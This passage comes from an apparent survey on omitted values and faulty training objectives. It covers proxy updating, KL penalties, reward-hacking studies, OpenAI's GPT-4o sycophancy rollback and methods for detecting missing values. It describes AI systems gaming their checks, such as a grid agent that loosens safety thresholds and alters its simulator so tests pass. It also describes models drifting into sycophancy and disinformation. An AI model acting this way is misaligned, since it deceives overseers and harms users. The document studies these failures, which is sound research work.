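In the example, raising any attribute by one point adds one point of utility. For an attribute at level s, a small rise uses 2s units of resources per point, so the sensitivity is 1/(2s). At the start, A and B have a sensitivity of 1/6, or 0.17, and C and D have 1/12, or 0.08. Moving resources from diversity to revenue therefore gains about twice as much utility as it loses, so A + B is the right proxy for now. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and moving resources no longer raises utility. By (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), A and B have fallen to 0.08 and C and D have risen to 0.13, so the system should be working on C + D instead. People should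 therefore drop the old proxy at (5, 5, 5, 5). In this example they could also stop optimising there, because no possible state has a utility above 20.

Theorem 3 guarantees that if the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any change near the current state that raises the proxy also raises utility. The guarantee ends when the top J + 1 sensitivities are equal, as they are at (5, 5, 5, 5).

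The guarantee also depends on three conditions. The system must not waste resources, so it can reduce diversity only to free resources for more revenue or engagement. Otherwise it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to replace the proxy before the guarantee runs out, and it must not hinder them from doing so.

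Combining the two remedies gives the best result. At each step, people choose the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes as the proxy, and the system holds the others fixed. The system could start from (3, 3, 6, 6) by balancing A against C, which brings both to 5.24 and utility to 19.5. Balancing B against D then brings utility to 19.97, and two more steps reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always approaches the best possible state if utility and costs have the usual diminishing-returns shape.

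However, updating the proxy requires people to know how much each attribute currently matters, including the ones they left out. The recommender's designers knew about well-being but couldn't measure it. If nobody had thought of it, they couldn't have learned that they needed to add it by calculating sensitivities.

### Why the gaps are unavoidable

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would state what each party should do in every possible situation, and nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means the promise to cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas, even though it looks complete.

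Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts to reasons for gaps in training objectives. People can't think of every situation, as with OpenAI's goblins. Covering a situation may take more effort than it seems worth. Courts can't enforce terms that nobody can verify, just as developers can't train on qualities that nobody knows how to score. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. They conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them. Experience with software supports their prediction, since even teams with detailed specifications kept finding new requirements.

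Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps with implied terms. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded for moving boxes, with no penalty for breakage, has no reason to go around the vase.

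The vase example also shows a weakness in having a system leave unmentioned things alone. If the boxes contain medical equipment for dying patients, the mover should knock over the vase when necessary. If the vase is sacred to those patients, perhaps she shouldn't. A rule that minimises changes to the room gives the same answer in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a robust solution must let a system consult the norms of the people around it, as the mover does.

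They wrote this in 2018, when few AI systems could have understood the question. Today's language models may have learned many such norms from their training text. But the mover respects an implied term partly because she would face consequences for breaking it, whereas a model in training faces consequences only if some score drops. Developers can check how well a model handles unstated requirements by keeping some requirements out of training, as *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes.

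Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also take a lesson from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that it can be better to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers have a reason to neglect creative problem-solving, which no test measures. A fixed salary may lead to better teaching overall. For an AI system, this would mean training less hard on a measurable objective when something important has no score.

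### How language models differ from the theorem

The theorem assumes that the system maximises the proxy and has no other link to what people value. A language model differs on both counts. Developers stop training long before the scores reach their maximum, and many penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The model also starts with habits learned from human writing.

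The basic worry still applies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, describes alignment training as compressing many-sided human intentions into a few scores and then optimising those. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's theory to this situation. In their model, the limited resource is effort, which the AI system divides among the different qualities of its work. How much a quality counts depends on whether the evaluation covers it:

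measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much people care about the quality and r is its weight in the reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the system's behaviour depends on the evaluation rather than on values it has already absorbed. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

Suppose there are two qualities, w and r are 1 for both, only one is measured, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. People would want an even split of effort. With λ at 0.5, the measured quality gets 80% of the effort and the other gets 20%. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99% to 1%. So unmeasured values lose out, as in Theorem 1, but what the model learned earlier can keep them above their minimum.

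This theory assumes that effort is scarce, so it fits some omitted values better than others. Checking whether a script will delete someone's files takes effort that could go into passing tests. But leaving out a goblin takes no effort, so the theory can't explain the habit of including them.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems get more tools, because tools interact. Five tools form 10 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so the share of interactions that developers can evaluate shrinks unless their evaluation budget grows as fast. But this assumes that each interaction needs its own check. A single check that the user's files are intact at the end of a task would catch damage from many combinations of tools.

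Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about very capable systems. They imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could patch this failure once they saw it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove that a fixed proxy would be safe for a sufficiently capable system to optimise only if it contained an impractical amount of information about what people want.

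The same paper proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers provide, there is some proxy that, when optimised a moderate amount, gives a better result than no optimisation. The proof doesn't establish what that amount is.

Both results come from a very abstract setting. The main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, whereas people's values follow patterns that a language model can learn. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that generalising within a group wouldn't help much, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. They also leave open whether the theorem applies to a system that its developers stopped training early and then deployed without further learning. Many language models are trained and deployed this way.

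### Staying close to a reference model

The usual penalty relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's probabilities for different responses differ from the reference model's. Training then maximises:

reward − β × KL divergence

The larger β is, the more the model is penalised for moving away from the original, and the closer it stays. In the best solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by exp(reward/β). Training therefore makes rewarded responses more common but does not add any that had zero probability before.

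What happens to an unmeasured value depends on whether it is correlated with the reward. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, and β is set so that passing multiplies a run's odds by nine. Nobody scores whether the user's edits survive. The table gives two invented cases, one where the edits don't affect whether the tests pass and one where they tend to make the tests fail.

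| Kind of run | Unrelated: before | Unrelated: after | In conflict: before | In conflict: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, edits survive | 25% | 45% | 10% | 18% |
| Tests pass, edits deleted | 25% | 45% | 40% | 72% |
| Tests fail, edits survive | 25% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| Tests fail, edits deleted | 25% | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| All runs where edits survive | 50% | 50% | 50% | 26% |

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves the general rule that the change in safety is no larger than the covariance between safety and the factor by which training boosts each response, divided by the average factor. If the reward and safety are statistically independent, safety doesn't change at all. The rule also covers the goblins, because it holds regardless of why a reward and a value conflict.

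They tested this on six models that developers had trained on maths or code with automatically checkable rewards and no reward for safety. They gave each model, and the model it started from, harmful requests from five datasets. Average harmfulness, scored from 0 to 4, changed by −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Two other models, trained on worked examples instead, became more harmful by 0.83 points and gave harmful answers about 25 percentage points more often.

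The KL penalty probably did little to limit the damage. In the models that Cho and colleagues trained themselves, β was 0.0001 or 0.001. Even at 0.001, the formula would let training multiply the odds of a correct answer by e to the power of 1,000, which is effectively no limit. More likely, the damage was limited because solving maths problems has little to do with answering harmful requests, and because training stopped early. The average also hides some variation. On the largest dataset, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, while one maths model's rate fell from 62.6% to 38%.

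The results differ when the reward and the unmeasured value conflict. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between the two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought. The researchers prompted the models to stay truthful, but the training did not measure whether they did.

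Another model then checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content and found more of it in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. With the variant method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Exaggeration attracts attention, so the covariance rule explains the increase. The good habits these models had learned from human writing, and a training run of only one pass through the data, were not enough to protect their honesty.

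Two of El and Zou's results fit less well with the idea that competition causes the harm. Llama's rate of disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while its posts became more popular. Under the simpler method, Qwen's sales pitches barely became more persuasive, winning 50.08% of comparisons with the original model's, but they misrepresented the product more often (1.4%, up from 0.9%). Some of the harm may therefore come from retraining in general rather than from competition.

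### When the penalty fails

El and Zou's training formula had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so a KL penalty might have helped, but direct tests of such penalties are discouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on scores from a weaker judge and measured the results with a stronger one. The model exploited the weaker judge's mistakes to a similar degree with no KL penalty and with penalty weights (β) of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

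*ARMOR* (2026) offers an explanation for why the KL penalty does little to stop a model from abandoning most of its normal behaviour for one shortcut. The penalty discourages responses that the reference model would rarely give, so it stays small if the reference model sometimes took that shortcut too. Suppose the reference model deletes conflicting edits in one run out of 20. A model that always deletes them has a KL divergence of only ln 20, or about 3. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.03 points of reward, so deleting edits increases the total reward if it raises the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

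Other measures of distance are stricter. The chi-squared divergence, for example, squares the ratio between new and old probabilities, so the same change measures 19 units instead of 3. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that a chi-squared limit gives guarantees that a KL limit can't.

The damage also depends on how often the reward contains very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can work well if such errors are extremely rare. If they are more common, or "heavy-tailed", a model can earn unlimited reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than before. Very large errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models they measured, but they warn that this may not be true of future rewards.

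This kind of limit also preserves whatever the reference model does, good or bad. If the reference model already mixes languages, as the one behind R1-Zero apparently did, staying close to it won't make the text more readable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how, with a poor reference model, a tight limit keeps performance poor, while a loose one lets the system exploit the faulty reward again.

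Tight limits can also hinder useful learning. Training a model on a narrow harmful task sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty suppresses this effect, but also makes it much harder for the model to learn harmless tasks that are unlike what it did before. A little training without the penalty can bring the wider misbehaviour back.

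Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large projects that trained reasoning models successfully without it. One of them argued that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. The paper calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty proxy can do without correcting the proxy.

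### Updating the proxy in practice

Developers can also loosen the limit in stages by periodically making the current model the new reference. In theory, doing this k times should have the same effect as dividing β by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which the two approaches earned similar scores from the reward model, but moving the reference gave significantly better results by the true measure. So the route that training takes seems to matter, as well as how far it goes.

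Moving the reference leaves the objective unchanged. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the closest test of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, which is to update the objective. An earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, summarised in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), had shown why updates might be needed. As training moved a model further from its starting point, its score from the reward model diverged from its score from a separate, held-out reward model. One reason is that the trained model starts to write responses unlike any that the reward model learned from.

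Wolf and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model in rounds. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a much larger reward model, used in place of human judges, chose the better answer to each prompt. The researchers trained a new small reward model on those choices, then trained the language model against it. Over four rounds, the small reward models came closer to the large one's preferences, and the language model exploited them less. Keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds worked far better than using only the latest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth.

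The model that each round started from also made a difference. Restarting from the original model every time was reliable but lost the progress made in earlier rounds. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from bad behaviour they had learned early, which suggests that an update can come too late to undo the damage.

The experiment supports regular updating, but under easy conditions. The language model was tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters, and the stand-in for people had preferences that never changed. The updates corrected a reward model that had learned those preferences badly, but they couldn't have added a value that the stand-in ignored. Similarly, people who judge a coding agent only by the code it hands over won't learn that it deleted someone's files along the way, however many pairs they compare.

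## Noticing that a value is missing

No training score measures an omitted value, so developers have to notice the gap by watching how the system behaves in use and how people react to it. Operators usually receive complaints first, then incident reports. Records of ordinary use and statistical analysis of feedback take longer to interpret, but they can reveal needs that nobody has complained about.

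### Complaints and reviews

Users sometimes describe a missing requirement themselves. A disabled user of a parking app wrote that the app couldn't find any hospital parking, which made it useless to someone who can't walk far to pay for a ticket. But popular apps receive thousands of reviews a day, so developers need software to pick out the ones worth reading.

Obie, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews*, built a program to detect value violations in user reviews. They collected recent reviews of 12 Android apps, including Minecraft, TikTok and the parking app PayByPhone, and kept the 22,119 that had at least three words. The program flagged 5,851 violations, which they give as 26.5% of the reviews.

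The program relies on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts 58 human values into ten categories, such as security and benevolence. The researchers compiled a list of related words, including opposites, for each of 50 of these values. The program corrects a review's spelling, drops common words such as "the", and calculates the share of the remaining words that is on each value's list. It reports a violation of a value if that value's share is at least 5% and the review's tone is negative or neutral.

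Two researchers checked the program by labelling 709 reviews by hand. Of the violations the program reported, 69% were real, and it found 83% of all the real ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 4,040 of the 5,851 reported violations were real and the program missed about 830 others, so the true share was nearer 22%. The share may be even lower, because the researchers may have counted labels instead of reviews. The program could assign several values to one review, and the totals for the ten categories add up to exactly 5,851.

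The 5% rule also makes short reviews easier to flag than long ones. A single matching word is enough in a review of up to 20 words, while a careful complaint of 100 words needs five. Some matches are odd. The program reported a violation of obedience because a Minecraft player mentioned having "tamed" parrots, and a violation of curiosity because someone couldn't "find" out how to delete notes. Helpfulness, pleasure and curiosity account for 57% of all the labels, which suggests the program mostly detected ordinary dissatisfaction. It could help a developer choose which reviews to read, but the 26.5% is a poor estimate of how often apps violate people's values.

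A second study shows that keywords can produce many false alarms without a check on tone. Obie, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Violation of Honesty in Mobile Apps*, searched 236,660 reviews for 48 words related to honesty and found 4,885 matches. They read the matches and found that only 401 (8%) described a violation. They then trained a classifier on these 401 and an equal number of false alarms, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. But half of the classifier's examples were real violations, compared with 8% of the keyword matches. If it made errors at the same rates on all the matches, only about 58% of the violations it reported would be real.

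Even a perfect classifier would find only the problems that people describe in reviews. It would miss users who gave up on the app without writing one, and a blind patient who can't use the clinic's calendar may not be able to use the review form either. Companies can also remove criticism, and deleting reviews was one of the ten kinds of dishonesty that users complained about in the honesty study.

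Some of the people a system harms never use it. Obie, Hussain and colleagues give the example of Robodebt, an automated system that sent inaccurate debt notices to Australians on welfare. The people who received the notices had no app to review, and the government waived or refunded the debts only after a public outcry.

### Incident reports

An incident report describes a particular event, so it works best when harm is sudden and visible. The trained operators who filed the spacecraft anomaly reports and the users who lost files to GPT-5.6 all had specific events to describe.

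Most people who use a chatbot have no training in what it should do and no duty to report anything. They may blame themselves for a bad result or assume that the product is supposed to work that way. A reporting form can make this worse if its only categories are "false", "offensive", "dangerous" and "other", because a complaint about an unlisted value ends up under "other" or never gets written. A form that asks what surprised the user would make such complaints more likely to be written and noticed.

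Harm that builds up slowly is harder still to report. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot's approval may never have a conversation that seems to have gone wrong, and may rate every one highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can miss problems that written complaints describe, though ratings are easier to count. Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*, read 2,000 comments on a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In 315 of the comments, someone objected that a post violated a human value, for example because spammers could use the code. Yet 76% of those posts had no downvotes. Users lose some reputation on the site when they vote down an answer, which may partly explain this.

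OpenAI ran into a more serious version of the problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update's changes included better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

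This can happen even if no one changes the primary reward. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes the flattering answer win by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI tested the new model before release. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users. People seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'.

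After talking to the model, some of OpenAI's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company's pre-launch tests didn't check for it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and models' tendency to mirror their users, but had not made that work part of the launch process.

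OpenAI trusted the good numbers over a few people's unease and began the release on Thursday 24 April, finishing the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had clearly shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

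The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI only needed to notice that the model was sycophantic, but none of the launch tests measured that. The A/B test was especially poor protection because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had started to reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

Part of the gap was new, though. OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Flattery about an essay may only be annoying, but encouraging someone to stop a treatment or leave a job can do real damage.

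OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published first, puts more of the blame on focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one response, so it can't show that they regretted the advice a month later. The account also notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality can't suit them all.

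OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early.

### Values in ordinary conversations

Developers can also look for values in the conversations themselves, without waiting for anyone to rate or report them. Anthropic did this with its chatbot Claude in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The study sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to exercise judgement rather than just state facts. To protect privacy, only Claude models read the conversations.

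The researchers counted something as a value if it seemed to guide how Claude responded. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, that could count as "personal agency". They found 3,307 values and sorted them into 266 groups, then combined these into 26 larger groups and five broad categories. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), but three-quarters of the values appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

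Such a list is good at revealing unwanted values. The rare entries, most of which appeared in about 0.01% of cases, or roughly 30 conversations, included "dominance" and "amorality". They led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), which they reported to Anthropic's safety teams.

A missing value is harder to find this way, because the model doesn't display it. One approach would be to look for situations where an expected value is unusually rare. Huang and colleagues compare how often a value appears in a type of task (O) with how often it would appear if the two were unrelated (E):

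r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

Here p is the value's share of all cases and q is the task's share. A result beyond 4.33 counts as significant. For instance, "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice.

Suppose 5% of 100,000 conversations are about relationships and "healthy boundaries" appears in 2% of all conversations. It should appear in about 100 of the relationship conversations. If it appears in only 50, r is −5.2, and somebody should read a few of the relationship conversations. A low number doesn't prove a fault, since most of those users might have been asking what to buy for an anniversary. This check also works only for values the developer has thought of or seen on a list from other conversations.

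Comparing the model's values with the users' own might reveal more, but there is less data on users because the researchers, to protect privacy, counted only values that users stated outright. In their example, someone choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion says that everyone should come and that the trip should strengthen family bonds. The researchers would record "family bonds" but wouldn't infer a concern for relatives who can't afford the resort. Specifications miss this kind of need for the same reason, because nobody states it.

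The analysis found no stated user value in 54.9% of conversations. With a separate prompt about how Claude had responded to the user's values, it found such values in 64.3%, so the count depends considerably on the prompt. Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time, which is better evidence that the listed values were present than that the list was complete. Claude may also be quick to see helpfulness in its own work.

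The privacy method makes rare needs even harder to notice because it removes anything that appears in only one or a few conversations. If just two people in a week ask for help with an uncommon disability, the method may delete the details that make their conversations informative. The method also requires many real users, so it can't find anything before release.

When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted the user. The researchers leave open whether this mirroring is sensitivity or sycophancy. Counting values can't settle the question, because a good adviser and a flatterer may both tell someone who values honesty that honesty matters.

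### Where models disagree

Researchers can also use the list of values to test models before anyone complains. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs of values from it and had AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. They ended up with more than 410,000 requests. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

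The researchers gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each of the two values, another model scored every response from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value, a measure of how spread out they are, and used the larger of the two results. If six responses score 6 and the other six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests reached that threshold.

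Models trained on clear guidance should behave alike, so disagreement among them may mean that the guidance is unclear or absent. To test this idea, one study checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, with three AI judges voting on each response. All five models failed on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When every possible answer to a request seems to break some rule, the rules may conflict.

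Cases where every model passed are more relevant to omitted values. One user who lived in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, and the judges found that they all complied with the spec. But some models also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. Most people would consider the first kind of answer much better, but the spec didn't distinguish between the two.

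The judges were not very reliable. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses as problematic, the other two each flagged about 36%, and any two judges agreed roughly 70% of the time. The researchers attribute most disagreements to different readings of the document. For example, when a user asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one judge found no false statement in the response, while another classed the omission itself as inaccurate.

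The method needs no users, so a developer could run it before launch. But it can't detect a fault that all the models share, because 12 equally sycophantic models would have a standard deviation of zero. The requests also come from values Claude had already displayed, so no test can start from a value that Claude never expresses.

Other researchers have since reused the list in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), treating all 266 groups as fairly elementary behaviours. They also derived a second set of about 70 values from a behaviour specification. The two sets divide up behaviour differently, so the difference in size doesn't show how many values the specification omits, but a developer could check which entries on the longer list it covers.

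### Feedback that the known objectives can't explain

Research on robots offers a more direct statistical sign that a value is missing. A robot normally interprets a person's correction in terms of the features it already represents. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had the robot first estimate how well those features could explain the correction, since a poor fit suggests that something is missing.

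Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee and tracks only one feature, the cup's distance from the table. If someone pushes the arm straight down, the robot can reasonably infer that they want the cup lower. But if they twist the arm to keep the cup upright, the cup may also move down slightly, and a robot that learns from every push would wrongly infer that they care about the cup's distance from the table.

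The two pushes differ in efficiency. Twisting the arm is a wasteful way to lower a cup, so the person probably wanted something else. The estimate of how well the known features explain a push is:

β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, ‖u‖ is its size, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A push is made up of k separate forces (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ is how much people dislike effort.

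This example assumes that λ is 1 and both pushes have a size of 5. A push of 4.9 would have lowered the cup as much as the downward push did, so β for the downward push is 7 / (2 × (25 − 24.01)), or about 3.5. A push of 1 would have lowered the cup as much as the twist did, so β for the twist is 7 / (2 × (25 − 1)), or about 0.15. The twist fits the known feature about 24 times worse.

These numbers mean little by themselves, so the researchers calibrated them with pushes whose purpose they knew. This let the robot convert β into a probability, p, that its known features explained a push. It then updated its idea of what the person wanted:

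new weight = old weight − α × p × change in the feature

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. The robot learns as usual when p is close to 1 and hardly at all when p is close to 0.

Twelve people tested this on four tasks. In two of them, the robot's model included the feature that people had to correct, and in the other two it didn't. When the feature was missing, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a method that learned fully from every push. There was no significant difference when the model included the feature. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with the new method, although they didn't feel that the robot understood the task or completed it any better. That makes sense, since the method only teaches the robot to ignore what it can't interpret and doesn't teach it the missing feature.

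The method can fail when a feature in the robot's model happens to correlate with the missing one. In another experiment, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot's model had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the model did have a feature for. The robot inferred from those movements, with high confidence, that people wanted to protect the laptop.

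The feedback on GPT-4o would probably have hidden its sycophancy in a similar way. A thumbs-up for flattery is easy to mistake for a thumbs-up for a helpful answer, so it would not have looked strange.

A poor fit can also occur when no value is missing. The robot's designers had defined staying close to the table in a way that favoured lowering the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. Their movements fitted badly even though the robot already had the feature, and their purpose became clear only when all 12 people's demonstrations were combined.

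Suppose two chatbot answers score equally on every known objective. One person's preference for the first could be chance, but if 80 out of 100 people prefer it, they almost certainly share a reason that the objectives leave out.

Large models make the test harder because they can fit some explanation to almost any single piece of feedback. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem and expect that only a large and varied set of corrections would show that no single explanation fits them all.

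### What preference data can reveal

For language models, the nearest equivalent is to find out what people's choices between responses depend on, without deciding in advance what to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this and applies it to seven widely used preference datasets.

The researchers first convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences using 32 recurring features, with only about four active for each pair. A language model gives each feature a name, such as "uses emojis", based on examples. Finally, the researchers calculate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

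On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request reduced a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the strongest examples, people had often voted for unsafe content over a correct refusal. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, people preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests. A developer who combined the two would be training on contradictory preferences about safety, possibly without knowing it.

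The features are also easy to misread. In a dataset called Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability reduced a response's chance of being chosen by 34 points, although three-quarters of the people judging described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that these responses lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. But a reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

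Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, the votes can't show whether people would have preferred a religious perspective. Similarly, if both coding runs in every pair leave the user's files intact, the votes can't show how much people mind losing them. Developers can check whether the responses differ in these ways before they pay anyone to vote, because the first steps of the method need only the responses.

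How developers produce the responses greatly affects how those responses differ. People in two of the datasets received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. For one dataset, developers collected answers from 21 models, and these differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. For the other, they asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in what they recommended.

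The method also gives a rough idea of how much the features leave unexplained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, while an ordinary reward model reached 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest could include a value that nobody has named, but it could also be many small differences that 32 features are too few to describe.

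Some people in the Community Alignment dataset also explained why they chose a response. About 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair of responses, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The other 40% would be a sensible place to start looking for missing values, although many are probably vague.

Developers now also use AI models as judges, and these models' preferences need the same scrutiny. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares several methods for finding what drives those preferences, and reports that sparse autoencoders produce features that are much easier to interpret than those from the other methods.

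Averages over people can hide values too. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points reduced a response's chance of winning by 48 points, one of the strongest effects in the data. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the people judging preferred paragraphs. They could estimate this only because the dataset recorded who cast each vote.

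## Tracing the gap and deciding what to change

After noticing that a value is missing, developers have to find out where it was lost. It may never have been written down, or it may be in the specification but not in the training data, and these faults need different repairs. Software engineers look for similar faults by following recorded links from a requirement to its origin and to the code and tests for it.

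### Backwards to a reason, forwards to the code

Suppose the clinic's booking program refuses appointments less than two hours ahead, and a programmer who sees no point in the rule wants to delete it. Backward tracing means following a requirement back to the person who asked for it and their reason. Here it leads to a nurse who needs two hours to sterilise equipment, so the programmer knows whom to ask before deleting the rule.

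Forward tracing follows the links the other way, from a requirement to its code and tests. If the clinic buys a faster steriliser and the limit drops to one hour, the links lead to the two files and three tests that need changing. A requirement with no link to any code may never have been built, and one with no test may have stopped working without anyone noticing.

In *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed 67 articles and interviewed ten practitioners about backward tracing. They found 13 uses for it, such as finding someone who can explain an unclear requirement, recalling past decisions, and judging how important a requirement is by where it came from. Consultants saw more uses than people working on a single project did, probably because companies tend to call consultants in when something has already gone wrong. The researchers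 recorded benefits that people expect or report, but didn't measure them.

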